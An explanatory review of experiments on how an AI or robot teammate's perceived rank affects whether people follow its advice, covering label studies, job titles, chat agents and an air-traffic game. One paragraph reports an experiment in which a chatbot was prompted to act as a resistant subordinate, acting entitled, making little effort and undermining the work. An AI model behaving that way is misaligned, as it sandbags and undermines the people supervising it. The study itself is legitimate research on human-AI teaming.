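# How the Perceived Rank of an AI Teammate Affects Whether People Follow Its Recommendations

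## What rank means for a machine, and how acceptance is measured

*Perceived rank* is whether a person who shares a task with an artificial agent sees it as a superior, a peer or a subordinate. Researchers in psychology, robotics and management study it because rank affects whose advice people follow when the advisers are human, and it is not obvious that the same holds when the adviser is software.

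*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) uses an air-traffic game in which a person guides several aircraft across a screen to a landing strip. A red rectangle marks a zone where enemy fire may destroy them. Now and then an AI teammate recommends a route, shown by a green tick or arrow over an aircraft. The person can click the tick to accept the route, click a red cross to reject it, steer the aircraft by hand, or ignore the recommendation. There may be eight aircraft in the air, and the clock counts down from 40 seconds. Before the mission, the person sees a picture of the teammate in an army-green shirt with one, two or three stars. The person always has two stars. The advice has the same error rate however many stars the teammate has, so its quality cannot explain any difference between ranks in how often people click the tick.

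### Title, control, expertise and status

Stars are a title, which is only one thing "rank" can mean. Another is *formal authority*, the right to direct or decide that comes with a position. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish it from *real authority*, which is effective control over what happens. They note that shareholders formally control a board, but top executives may dominate it and then rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

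Their explanation rests on information. A principal has the right to choose among projects, and she learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*. Her subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If she knows, she picks her own favourite. If she does not know and he does, she approves his proposal, since a blind pick could turn out much worse. His choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although he has no right to decide anything. Her expected payoff is

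*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *B* is the profit from her favourite project, *α* is the fraction of *B* that she can expect from his favourite, and *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to inform herself. Overload and urgency both lower *E*, and so they hand real authority to the subordinate while every title stays where it was. Someone with eight aircraft and 40 seconds is in roughly that position towards the routing software. (Only roughly: the subordinate in the model either knows the answer or admits that he does not, whereas the routing software is sometimes wrong without any sign of it.)

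Robotics researchers use the terms "formal authority" and "real authority" more narrowly. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) treated a robot's role as its formal authority and its control over monetary rewards and penalties as its real authority, and varied the two separately.

*Expert power* is influence that comes from being seen as more knowledgeable or skilled. The term comes from a classic list by the psychologists French and Raven, which Hou, Cheon and Jung (2024) applied to robots in *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*. The perception need not reflect actual knowledge. In one experiment that they reinterpret, a robot seemed more knowledgeable merely because it spoke with a male voice. *Status*, finally, is general social standing, meaning esteem, honour and respect. It can lead to power but is distinct from it. Hou and colleagues found that robotics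 researchers had paid it little direct attention, probably because esteem seems so human.

The routing agent could hold any of the four without the others. If the air force names it mission commander, so that no route is valid without its approval, but it approves whatever the operator submits, it has only formal authority. If it is an assistant but sets the operator's bonus, it has real authority. If it is an assistant with no control over her bonus, but she believes it reads enemy fire better than she does, it has expert power. She will weigh its advice heavily but can still overrule it. If it is a celebrated system that visitors come to admire but has no part in choosing routes, it has only status.

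In real experiments, an agent's three stars may suggest skill as well as seniority. If so, people who follow the agent's advice are deferring to its presumed expertise rather than its rank. The three-star agent in the aircraft game also has a superior's badge but no authority to give orders, because an experimenter can only measure whether people accept advice if they are free to refuse it.

*Legitimacy* is a separate concept, the belief that someone or something is entitled to the authority they exercise. An organisation can assign a title, but it cannot make the people subject to that authority believe it is deserved. Hou and colleagues note that some sociologists define authority itself as "accepted power".

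### Teammate or tool

People consider a machine's rank only once they treat it as something like a member of the team rather than a tool. A *human-autonomy team* has at least one person and one artificial agent, each with its own role, working towards a shared goal.

A machine is usually considered a teammate rather than a tool if it has agency, meaning the capability and authority to act on its own initiative. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, explain this with two machines that a pilot's life can depend on. A pilot readily sets an autopilot's heading and altitude because its function is rigid and easy to verify. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman, because the pilot would have to give up control and believe that the drone will help when it matters.

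Agency alone does not seem to be enough to make a machine a teammate. Lyons and colleagues describe a warehouse cart that plans and chooses goals with great independence but has no social relationship with anybody. They also require communication, a way for the person to understand the machine's intent, a shared understanding of the task, and interdependence. They concede that the line between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder". When researchers asked workers about technologies the workers considered intelligent, about a third of them called the technologies teammates.

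In experiments on human-AI teams, "teammate" covers many roles but most often means an adviser below the human. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers containing 54 studies. In the largest cluster, 18 studies, one AI system advises one person, who stays in charge and makes the final decision. Across all the studies, the AI advised others in 32 and managed others in two, while people managed in 20. There is therefore much less evidence about machines placed above people.

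Some researchers would stop using the word "teammate" for AI. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to speak of powerful tools instead, because he thinks "teammate" blurs who is responsible and encourages machines that mimic human sociability. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, objects to "partner" as well. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*, he calls it a mistake because it attributes human characteristics to AI. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes a different model for military systems, the handler and the dog, which keeps the bond and the familiarity but places the human firmly in charge of something that is not, or not yet, an agent. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) keeps the word but doesn't use it to mean that the software is a person. Vendors have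 made the dispute a practical one. According to an article reposted as ISPR's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released tools for managing teams of AI agents between April and July 2026, and advertising presented many of these agents as digital colleagues.

Calling an AI a "teammate" raises its rank from instrument to something near a peer, but it is doubtful that the label alone changes how people respond. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) told some students that they and a computer formed the "blue team". This had no detectable effect on how the students regarded the computer or how far they followed it. Telling students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer changed both. *What's in a Name?* (2026) separated the role people perceive from the role presented to them. In its survey of employees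 who used AI at work, those who saw the AI as a teammate were also more accepting of it. The survey cannot establish cause and effect, since people who like a system may come to see it as a teammate. In experiments with written scenarios, the label "teammate" led people to attribute more of a mind to the AI, which was associated with greater acceptance. When the analysis held that attribution constant, the label was negatively related to some measures of acceptance. Perceived rank should therefore be treated as a separate variable from the rank a label presents, which is all that most experiments can set.

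### Two predictions about a machine of higher rank

The argument that people will defer to a high-ranking machine starts from the "computers are social actors" view, which Clifford Nass and others developed in the 1990s. It holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know the machines do not warrant it. If these rules extend to rank, people should accept more recommendations from a senior machine than from a junior one. Gall and Stanton drew this prediction from research on small military teams, where people trust a high-ranking soldier because of the rank before they know anything about the individual. They added that the machine must seem human enough to trigger the social response, so high rank should increase acceptance for an agent with a human face but not for one that looks like a machine.

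A failed replication has cast serious doubt on this view. In the original politeness experiment, people rated a computer tutor at 5.6 out of 10 when the same computer asked for the rating and at 4.5 when a different computer asked, as if to spare the first one's feelings. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people instead of 20 and got 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may hold only for technology that is still new to people. The replication tested politeness towards a plain desktop machine, not deference to a talking one, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* is based on the expectation that chatbots still trigger the response because they are newer and give more social cues. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes another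 amendment to the theory, in which people with long experience of such systems develop separate habits for dealing with them and stop applying the ones they use with humans. If so, a rank effect found among people who had never interacted with a robot may not carry over to people who talk to an AI system every day.

The opposite prediction is that higher rank lowers acceptance, because people who see a machine as a servant may take its promotion as an affront. "Robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour, and most of the roles that researchers have given robots are low ones, such as server, assistant or student. Hou and colleagues conclude that people generally prefer robots with little power and that the ordinary ways of showing authority tend to backfire when a robot uses them. Even people who don't see the machine as a servant may doubt its right to lead. Saunderson, quoted in University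 of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, points out that people have few relationships with robots and no sense of shared identity with them, so they may struggle to see one as a legitimate authority.

These predictions are partly compatible. People also resist human bosses whose right to lead they doubt, so someone who rejects a high-ranking robot's advice could be applying the same social rules they apply to humans. A drop in acceptance is evidence against the simple prediction that rank brings deference, but it doesn't show that people have stopped treating the machine socially. To test whether they have, an experimenter would need to compare the robot with a human who has the same rank, and an equally doubtful claim to it, in the same task.

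### Measuring whether people follow

*Acceptance* is acting on a recommendation that one was free to reject. *Compliance* is doing what a request, rule or order demands, and an order presupposes that whoever gives it has the right to. *Reliance* is leaving part of the task to the machine without doing it or checking it oneself, as a pilot does with an autopilot. *Trust* is a state of mind, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects a good outcome, and researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires.

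Software can log each time a person accepts a recommendation, but the log doesn't show the person's reasons. Gall and Stanton counted a click on the green tick as trust and everything else as no trust, so an operator who was too busy to notice the tick falls into the same category as one who judged the route to be bad. "Trusted more" in their title therefore means "accepted more often". A person may also accept a route they would have chosen anyway. To account for this, researchers can record each person's own answer first and then measure how much it changes after the recommendation. Nass and colleagues had students rank survival items before seeing the computer's ranking, which the software always made differ from the student's own by the same amount. Saunderson and Nejat likewise looked at whether people switched from their own answers to the robot's suggestion.

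Even a clean measure of how far people move toward a recommendation does not show whether they should have moved. *Miscalibrated deference* means following a teammate more, or less, than the quality of its advice warrants, and researchers can detect it only by comparing what people did with what was correct. The aircraft game had false-positive and false-negative rates of 10 per cent each, so an operator who clicked every tick would look completely trusting but would also follow every mistaken route.

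Compliance shows that an order worked but is weak evidence of belief, because people also obey out of politeness or fear of a penalty. Reliance is the hardest to observe, because somebody who leaves the machine alone may have stopped paying attention, or may have silently checked its work and found it fine. Researchers can ask about such things directly in questionnaires, but people do not always act as they answer. Nass and colleagues measured openness to influence with a questionnaire and conformity through behaviour, and the two rose together. By contrast, Lyons and colleagues cite a case in which participants who saw why a route planner proposed redirecting a drone complied twice as often, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. Perhaps participants who knew the reason no longer needed trust to decide.

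Studies of rank often add two further instruments. One measures *power distance orientation*, how far a person thinks that those lower in a hierarchy should obey those above without question. Gall and Stanton used a seven-item scale that asks how far people agree with statements such as "Employees should not express disagreement to their managers." The other six items also cover obedience to authority and whether managers should make decisions without consulting others. All seven concern human workplaces. A high scorer who accepts the machine's title would presumably defer to it, while one who thinks that machines belong at the bottom of the hierarchy would presumably resent it more than most people would, and the scale does not distinguish between them.

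The other instrument is the *manipulation check*, a test of whether participants noticed the difference the experimenter intended. After every mission, Gall and Stanton asked participants to rate the teammate from one (follower) to seven (leader), and the averages for the six teammates all fell between 3.75 and 3.95. Participants may have overlooked the stars, or they may have seen them but rated the agent on its behavior, which was no more commanding with three stars than with one.

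## Telling people that the machine is their supervisor, peer or subordinate

An experimenter can make people aware of a machine's rank by telling them it is their supervisor, peer or subordinate. If the machine behaves the same way under each label, any difference in how people treat it must come from the label. Companies do something similar when they sell the same software as an "assistant" or a "manager".

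### A robot supervisor in a parts depot

*Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) reports one of the first experiments on robot coworkers. In it, 292 students each worked in a mock parts depot with a partner named Chip. The student had a list of parts that another team would supposedly assemble. Chip knew where every part was and carried the bins on a tray, but didn't know what was on the list and couldn't open drawers. So the student read out an item, Chip named the cabinet and drawer, and the student fetched the part. Filling four bins took about 20 minutes.

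For a third of the students, Chip was a man. For another third, Chip was a robot on wheels with a face, a full head of hair, a denim shirt, khaki trousers and a baseball cap. The rest met the same robot in a silver box. One man played all three, since he also steered the robot by radio from the next room and spoke through its loudspeaker, always from the same script. (About a fifth of the students who met the robot suspected that it was not really autonomous, but leaving them out did not change the pattern of results.)

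The written instructions told each student that Chip was their subordinate, their peer or their supervisor. Combining the three kinds of partner with the three labels gave nine groups of 32 or 33 students. The man playing Chip did not know which label the student had read, so he could not act more authoritatively when he was labelled the supervisor.

Hinds and colleagues had reason to expect that a one-word label would change how people worked with a robot. In earlier research on humans, observers saw more leader-like behaviour in a person labelled "leader", even when that person had plainly been chosen arbitrarily. Research on juries had found that people gave more weight to the opinions of those with prestigious occupations, even though the occupations were irrelevant to the case. If people respond to robots in the same way, students should rely most on a robot supervisor and feel least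 responsible when working under one.

To measure reliance, the researchers planted five anomalies in the task. In one, the list called for twelve bright green connectors, but the drawer held only eleven. One student asked the robot, Chip, whether another drawer had more and, when told that none did, asked whether a dark green one would do. In another, Chip responded as if it had misunderstood and sent the student to the wrong drawer. A coder watched the videotapes for cases in which a student failed to consult Chip even though it had better information, and the researchers reversed the result to get a reliance score from one to five. A second coder reviewed a tenth of the tapes and largely agreed (Cohen's κ = 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). "Reliance" here means asking the partner, not leaving work to the machine unchecked, and the score does not show whether the student acted on the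 answer.

The students noticed the label. They rated how far they had played a leading rather than a subservient role on a seven-point scale. Those whose machine was labelled a supervisor averaged 3.58, compared with 4.36 for a peer and 4.54 for a subordinate. The peer and subordinate ratings were much closer to each other than to the supervisor rating, perhaps because the student held the list and set the pace in every condition.

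The table gives the average scores under each label. Reliance is scored from one to five and the other measures from one to seven. The robot rows combine the two robots.

| Measure | Partner | Subordinate | Peer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on Chip | Robot | 4.51 | 4.60 | 4.41 |
| | Human | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.69 |
| Blame given to Chip | Robot | 3.13 | 3.07 | 3.83 |
| | Human | 3.20 | 3.12 | 3.50 |
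| Credit given to Chip | Robot | 4.47 | 4.39 | 4.08 |
| | Human | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.35 |
| Student's own sense of responsibility | Robot | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.74 |
| | Human | 4.65 | 4.85 | 4.95 |

Calling the robot a supervisor did not make students rely on it more. They relied on it slightly less than on a robot peer or subordinate, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .29). Whether Chip was a human or a robot mattered more, with students relying more on the man (4.73) than on the robots (4.50, p = .03).

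However, the scores were so high that the label had little room to raise them. Robot peers and subordinates already averaged about 4.55, so even a perfect score for supervisors would have been less than half a point higher. The reported test implies a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a point either way, so the supervisor label could have raised reliance by about a tenth of a point at most, or lowered it by up to four tenths. This rules out a large gain on this scale, but a large gain is still possible in a job where people have more reason to hesitate. Hinds and colleagues attribute the high scores to a routine task that posed little risk and for which the robot was clearly equipped.

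I would expect the measure to miss some deference in any case, because asking a question fits any rank.

Only Chip had information about what was in the drawers, so students had as much reason to consult it when it was their subordinate as when it was their boss. They could ask it for more green connectors without deferring to it, as a manager might ask a storekeeper. Rank should matter more when a student already has an opinion and Chip recommends something else, but the script gave few opportunities for that.

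The human rows of the table show that students relied on the man exactly as much when he was their supervisor as when he was their subordinate. Since the label made no difference for him either, it is hard to attribute the robot result to people refusing to grant rank to machines. More likely explanations are the task, the measure, or the weakness of a single word on an instruction sheet.

The label did change how students judged Chip afterwards. An experimenter gave every pair the same handwritten scores, from 72 to 100 per cent for the four bins, so that everyone had some failure to blame on someone and some success to credit. The robot followed the same script in every condition, but students blamed it more for errors when it was called a supervisor than when it was called a peer or subordinate (p < .001), and gave it less of the credit for successes (p = .01).

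Hinds and colleagues compare this to the undeserving boss in the comic strip *Dilbert*. Their main explanation is that the task gave a supervisor no chance to show impressive skill, and that people react badly to a superior whose skills or authority do not match the title. They add that their participants, who were about 20 years old on average, may just have had a low opinion of bosses. The lack of visible skill is easy to believe, because the script had Chip open each session by asking "What's first on the list?" and then wait for the student to read. That behaviour is helpful in a subordinate but looks idle in a supervisor.

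The wording of the questionnaire may also have contributed. The researchers replaced the word "partner" with Chip's role, so students under a supervisor had to say how far they held "my supervisor" responsible for any errors. Supervisors are expected to answer for errors, so some students may have been describing the job rather than blaming Chip. But this can't be the full explanation, because supervisors usually get credit for successes too, and here they got less.

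It is also unclear whether students were harsher on a robot boss than on a human one. They blamed the robots about seven tenths of a point more when the robots were supervisors, and they blamed the man about a third of a point more when he was. Hinds and colleagues report no test of whether these two increases differ, and with so few people in each group, the gap could easily be chance.

Students' own sense of responsibility hardly depended on the robot's label (p = .42), but those who worked with the silver box as their subordinate felt more responsible (5.24) than those who worked with any other robot (p = .01). Hinds and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to see such a robot as a tool, which can't take responsibility. Across the whole experiment, how much students relied on the robot was almost uncorrelated with how responsible they felt (r = −.06).

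### "Teammate", "support" and "tool"

Chip's partners could judge the robot by what it did over 20 minutes. In newer experiments on labels for AI systems, participants often read a short description and have to imagine the rest. This was true of both experiments in *What's in a Name?*, which appeared online in June 2026. Neither experiment used a label that ranked the AI above the person.

In one experiment, 485 students imagined that a human or an AI was joining their team, described as either a "teammate" or "support". They rated how much of a mind the newcomer had, which the researchers divided into agency (setting goals and acting on them) and conscious experience (having feelings and sensations). An AI "teammate" scored 4.68 out of 7 for agency and an AI "support" 4.35, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .062). The label made no difference for a human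 newcomer, who averaged 5.87 for agency. The researchers suggest that people already know roughly what to expect from a human but are unsure what an AI can do, so they use its description as a clue. If so, a label may influence what people think of a machine more than what they think of a person, at least before either has done anything.

The other experiment compared "teammate" with "tool", for an AI only, among 505 students. Here the more collaborative label clearly raised both agency and conscious experience. To see what this did for acceptance, the researchers split the label's effect in two:

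total effect = *ab* + *c′*,

where *a* is how far "teammate" raises the AI's perceived mind compared with "tool", *b* is how strongly perceived mind goes with acceptance, and *c′* is whatever remains. The two parts had opposite signs. For students' intention to interact with the AI, the part that ran through perceived agency was +0.13 and the remainder was −0.35. For perceived usefulness the figures were +0.10 and −0.27, and for ease of interaction +0.09 and −0.42. The researchers infer that the word "teammate" also sets off some reaction that counts against the AI, possibly a feeling of threat or worry about one's job.

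The negative *c′* may be partly a statistical artifact. The experimenters assigned the labels at random but could not control how much mind students perceived in the AI. Students who liked the sound of the AI for some unrelated reason may also have credited it with more agency, which would inflate *b*. Because the total effect is the sum of *ab* and *c′*, an inflated *ab* makes *c′* look more negative than it is. The researchers also acknowledge that the negative *c′* did not appear consistently across the studies. The total effect is safer to interpret because it depends only on the random assignment. For two of the three measures, the label did not correlate significantly with acceptance.

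Both experiments measured willingness rather than behaviour. Students rated how useful an imaginary AI would be, how easy it would be to deal with, whether they intended to interact with it and how far they would trust it. The accompanying survey was better in one respect, because its 751 respondents had a particular system from their own work in mind. But they also only filled in rating scales, and the researchers did not record whether they followed the system's advice.

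The researchers also excluded nearly half of the students from the analysis for failing questions about the scenario or other attention checks. The results may therefore not apply to employees who work with an AI teammate after only skimming the announcement about it.

### Assistants, managers, teachers and analysts

Job titles are closer to rank in the ordinary sense, and companies that sell conversational AI choose them freely. *When does the “assistant” heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) describes two therapy chatbots with nearly identical functions, one sold as a "coach" and the other as a "psychologist". Companies often prefer "assistant" because they expect people to like a helper, but some earlier research suggested that this was a mistake. In a 2022 study by Jeon, which Yanit cites, people found a customer-service AI more knowledgeable and likeable when it was called a "manager" rather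 than a "representative", and were more willing to follow its recommendations.

Yanit proposes that the better title depends on what is at stake. In three online experiments, each with about 300 people, participants read about an AI with either a lower or a higher title and rated how willing they would be to use it, adopt it for certain tasks or try it. One experiment showed a screenshot of Microsoft's Copilot and introduced the AI as "Nina", either a task assistant or a task manager. Another described a tutoring system, and the third an AI that helps people improve their credit scores. A separate group of 313 people had already rated how critical such tasks were, meaning how personal and private they were and how risky it would be if the AI did them badly. The figures below are averages on scales that go up to seven, with the lower title first.

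| Task | Criticality | Titles | Perceived status | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 4.54 | Task assistant / task manager | 2.95 / 4.39 | 5.14 / 5.46 |
| Tutoring | 4.98 | Teaching assistant / teacher | 3.12 / 3.83 | 5.22 / 5.54 |
| Credit scores | 5.44 | Credit assistant / credit analyst | 3.65 / 4.05 | 5.02 / 4.63 |

In office tasks and tutoring, people followed the machine's recommendations more when it had the higher title, but with credit scores they followed them less. All three differences are small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant (p = .03, .03 and .039).

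Yanit attributes the reversal to how people think under pressure. When little is at stake, they take a senior title as a sign of expertise and independence, so the AI seems more humanlike and therefore more competent. When a lot is at stake, they feel vulnerable, look for an ally, and protect their own standing by seeing the high-status machine as less human. The ratings fit this account, since the higher title raised perceived humanlikeness by about half a point for office tasks and tutoring but lowered it by a third of a point for credit scores.

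The results also fit a simpler explanation. A credit assistant sounds as if it works for the customer, while a credit analyst may well work for the bank. Participants rated the analyst as riskier on a scale that included whether the AI might work against them or exploit them, and this lowered their willingness to use it whether or not they thought it humanlike. An analyst also doesn't obviously outrank an assistant, and the gap in perceived status was smallest for that pair. Because each task had its own pair of titles, the experiments cannot separate the effect of higher stakes from the effect of the word "analyst". Testing the same two titles on both a trivial task and a serious one would separate these effects.

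Even the successful titles give little indication of rank relative to the user. A task manager manages tasks, and nothing in Nina's description suggests that she manages the user. Willingness to try a system also differs from acceptance of its recommendations. Participants never used any of the systems, so they had no recommendations to accept or reject, and someone willing to try an AI teacher could still ignore most of what it says.

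A higher title helped Nina but hurt the robot, Chip, and both results may arise because a higher title raises people's expectations. Someone who has seen only a screenshot has only the title to go on, so a manager sounds a little more capable than an assistant. Someone who has spent 20 minutes fetching parts can compare the expectation with the performance, and an unremarkable robot falls further short of "supervisor" than of "subordinate". Gall and Stanton, whose participants also saw their teammates at work, likewise found more trust at lower rank. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly. If it is right, a high title should not hurt a machine with obvious skill, which is close to what Hinds and colleagues suspected when they wrote that a more knowledgeable partner might produce different results.

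### Chat agents that lead and follow

Language models now let researchers have people judge a working AI instead of a description of one. In *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research* (2026), Becker, de Jong and colleagues describe a free platform they built, which places a customised chatbot inside an online study and logs every message. They demonstrated it with an AI named Charlie, which was a leader in one experiment and a subordinate in another.

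As leader, Charlie chatted with 172 people while they spent up to seven minutes writing a social media post. Charlie then graded the post, and the grade determined a bonus of up to 50 cents, so it had authority over pay as well as a title. For some participants, the researchers had prompted Charlie to use the techniques of charismatic speakers, such as metaphors and contrasts. For the others, Charlie was positive but neutral and matter-of-fact. People with the charismatic leader were more satisfied with it and earned 38 per cent more. A human rater who did not know which leader each person was assigned also scored their posts higher, but by a smaller margin (0.38 standard deviations, against 0.70 in Charlie's grading). The charismatic Charlie may have given higher grades to posts that echoed its own style.

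In the other experiment the roles were reversed, and 191 people supervised Charlie for five minutes while it worked on such a post. Charlie was either cooperative or resistant, which meant acting entitled, making little effort and undermining the work. The supervisors decided how much money, up to 25 cents each time, would go towards improving Charlie, and the researchers spent the total of $37.75 on a professional prompt engineer. The resistant Charlie received 17 per cent less money and scored about one and a half standard deviations lower on trust, but the resulting posts were not significantly worse. As in the parts depot, people's judgement of the machine changed much more than the measured work.

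These experiments measured behaviour (finished posts and money paid) as well as attitudes. They do not show the effect of Charlie's role, because within each experiment the role stayed the same and only Charlie's conduct changed. Comparing the leader in one experiment with the subordinate in the other would be a mistake, because the participants had different jobs and Charlie had different instructions. The researchers also did not measure whether people took up Charlie's suggestions, so the better posts under a charismatic leader could equally have come from more acceptance, greater effort or better advice.

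Changing how Charlie behaved shifted most outcomes by between a third of a standard deviation and one and a half, whereas changing an AI's job title shifted willingness to use it by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The comparison is rough, because Becker and colleagues designed the two versions of Charlie to behave very differently and the outcomes are not the same. But it gives some reason to think that a company will influence people less by giving its software a higher title than by changing how the software behaves.

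A direct test of the label would give Charlie the same instructions in every condition and change only the sentence that introduces it as leader, coworker or subordinate, with no power over pay in any condition. People would draft a post, receive the same suggested edits and then revise it. Comparing the two drafts would show which suggestions they accepted. If some of the edits made the post worse, the comparison would also show how often people deferred to bad advice. Researchers would need to pay participants, but the AI would cost almost nothing. Becker and colleagues spent 34 cents on model fees for an online experiment in which 191 people sent 1,066 messages.

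## Rank shown by stars: the air-traffic control experiment

Gall and Stanton's aircraft game is the most direct test of whether a machine's rank changes acceptance, because people received a steady flow of recommendations and could take or leave each one. By contrast, students in the parts depot asked Chip where things were, and people who read about an AI called a "task manager" never used it. In the aircraft game, participants accepted a larger share of the advice when the teammate had one star than when it had three, contrary to the prediction that rank brings deference. But this result is much less secure than the paper's title suggests, partly because so few people took part and partly because of what the software counted.

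### Twenty-four missions with six teammates

Gall and Stanton recruited 32 unpaid volunteers through a Facebook advertisement, and 31 of them, aged 20 to 56, finished the experiment. After two practice missions, they flew 24 missions in about half an hour as two-star players, four with each of six AI teammates. The order varied from person to person. Three teammates looked human and three looked like machines, and each set had a one-star subordinate, a two-star peer and a three-star superior.

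Players completed four missions with each teammate, two easy ones with four aircraft and two hard ones with up to eight. Some missions had passenger jets and others had drones carrying supplies. A jet with 23 passengers was worth 23 points, the same as a drone with 23 kilograms of supplies, so a player who cared only about the score had no reason to treat them differently.

The human-like teammates were three male faces with different eyes and hair. Their shirts had "AI" on them to remind participants that they were not human, and before each mission a synthetic voice with an Australian accent said, "I am here to help the mission succeed." The machine-like teammates were silent, and their three pictures were identical apart from the stars. Participants noticed the difference, rating the human-like teammates 4.76 on average on a seven-point scale of human likeness and the machine-like ones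 2.03.

Because every participant worked with all six teammates, the experiment could compare each person's behavior across ranks. In the parts depot, each student knew Chip under only one label, so a group could look more deferential just because it happened to contain more cooperative students. In the air-traffic control experiment, someone who clicks on every tick does so for every rank, and the habit doesn't affect the comparison. The advice was also equally reliable at every rank.

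### From odds to percentages

The software logged 8,195 decisions. Participants accepted a recommendation in 1,688 of them, about 21 per cent. The other 6,507 covered every other outcome, including steering an aircraft by hand.

Such a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that people distrusted their teammates. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* describes research in which professional air traffic controllers judged 256 replays of their own earlier solutions. They rejected 61 of them, nearly a quarter, possibly because controllers are inconsistent over time. If professionals reject their own solutions that often, amateurs with a 40-second limit will surely reject some good advice from a teammate they trust. Acceptance is therefore a noisy measure of trust, and comparing it between ranks is more useful than looking at its overall level.

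To answer it, Gall and Stanton used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a situation multiplies the odds of acceptance. Odds are the probability *p* that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*), and therefore *p* = odds / (1 + odds).

The regression's baseline is an easy passenger mission with a three-star, human-like teammate. The odds of acceptance in that case were 0.45, a probability of 0.45/1.45, or 31 per cent. Having a one-star teammate instead multiplied the odds by 1.56 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 1.88), raising them to 0.70, or a probability of 41 per cent. Acceptance was therefore about 1.3 times as likely with the one-star teammate. The paper says low-rank teammates were "1.56 times more likely to be trusted", but 1.56 is the ratio of the odds. An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the corresponding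 ratio of probabilities, and the two are close only when the event is rare.

Hard missions multiplied the odds by 0.43, which lowers the figure for the three-star teammate from 31 to 16 per cent and for the one-star teammate from 41 to 23 per cent. Giving the three-star teammate a machine-like appearance multiplied the odds by 0.68, which lowers its figure in the easy mission from 31 to 23 per cent. On these figures, demoting the teammate had about as large an effect as giving it a human face and voice, and both had a smaller effect than halving the number of aircraft.

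The effect of rank was uneven. Among the human-like teammates, the two-star peer did hardly better than the three-star superior (odds ratio 1.07, not statistically significant), so only the subordinate stood out. Among the machine-like teammates, both the peer (odds ratio 1.86) and the subordinate (1.68) did better than the superior. If people simply resented being outranked, the human-like peer should also have done better than the superior, since it did not outrank them.

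These results contradicted two of Gall and Stanton's three predictions about trust, because the superior did worse than the subordinate in both sets. As the third predicted, people accepted more from a human-like superior than from a machine-like one.

Even that finding fits poorly with earlier work on the same game. In *It's a disaster!*, SharifHeravi, Taylor and colleagues (2020), including Stanton, had 36 people play it with an AI partner that was either more or less human-like. Participants saw the more human-like version as less competent and less trustworthy, although the two were equally competent. The researchers suggested that its avatar may not have been human enough to produce the expected effect, but that would explain a lack of benefit better than it explains lower ratings. In the later experiment, only the human-like teammates spoke, so their friendly greeting may have had as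 much effect as their faces. It is also possible that results from experiments on this game with about 30 people do not replicate, which would cast doubt on the effect of rank too.

The cargo made no difference overall (odds ratio 1.00), but it changed the effect of rank for the machine-like teammates. Multiplying the relevant coefficients gives an odds ratio favoring the one-star machine over the three-star machine of only about 1.1 when the aircraft carried passengers, but 2.3 when they carried supplies. Yanit found the reverse with job titles, where people preferred the AI with the humbler title when more was at stake. Imaginary passengers may not have raised the stakes enough, since participants had nothing personal to lose. Still, the two results together give little support to the idea that people want a subordinate machine for serious decisions.

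### What the software counted

A more basic problem is that the number of decisions differed by rank. Every participant flew eight missions with teammates of each rank, or 248 missions per rank in total, so one would expect roughly equal numbers. The software logged 3,231 decisions with three-star teammates, 2,729 with two-star teammates and 2,235 with one-star teammates, or about 13, 11 and 9 per mission. Gall and Stanton list these totals but do not explain why they differ.

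The difference in the number of decisions matters because the acceptance rate is the number of acceptances divided by the number of decisions. An odds ratio of 1.56 and an overall rate of 21 per cent imply that participants accepted roughly 18 per cent of the time with three-star teammates and 26 per cent of the time with one-star teammates. At 13 and 9 decisions per mission respectively, both rates give about 2.3 acceptances, so people seem to have accepted about as often per mission with either teammate. Nearly all of the difference between the ranks is in the decisions that were not acceptances, about eleven per mission with a three-star teammate and about seven with a one-star teammate. This is a rough reconstruction because it applies one odds ratio to every kind of mission, but moderate changes to the assumptions do not alter it much.

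One possible explanation is that the game happened to show more recommendations in the missions with three-star teammates. A person can deal with only so many ticks in 40 seconds, so the share they accept will fall as the number on the screen rises, even if they trust the teammate just as much. Something similar clearly happened in the hard missions. The software logged three times as many decisions in hard missions as in easy ones, and the odds of trust fell by more than half in the regression. Yet the same kind of reconstruction suggests that participants accepted more recommendations per hard mission (about 2.8) than per easy one (about 1.8).

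The other possibility is that the game treated all ranks alike and participants steered by hand more often when their teammate had three stars. That would be a response to rank, since people would be taking the controls from a superior more readily than from a subordinate, but it would differ from rejecting a superior's advice. The paper reports only the total of 6,507 non-acceptances. A breakdown into rejections, ignored recommendations and manual steering would greatly help distinguish these possibilities.

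The regression also fits the data poorly. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common check that sorts decisions by their predicted chance of acceptance and compares the predictions with what people did, showed a significant mismatch. This alone would not be alarming, because with thousands of decisions the test detects even trivial mismatches. But the model leaves out the simple interaction between rank and difficulty while including interactions among three and four features. That simple interaction is the most important one to include because Gall and Stanton report that the decisions for the different ranks were unevenly spread over easy and hard missions.

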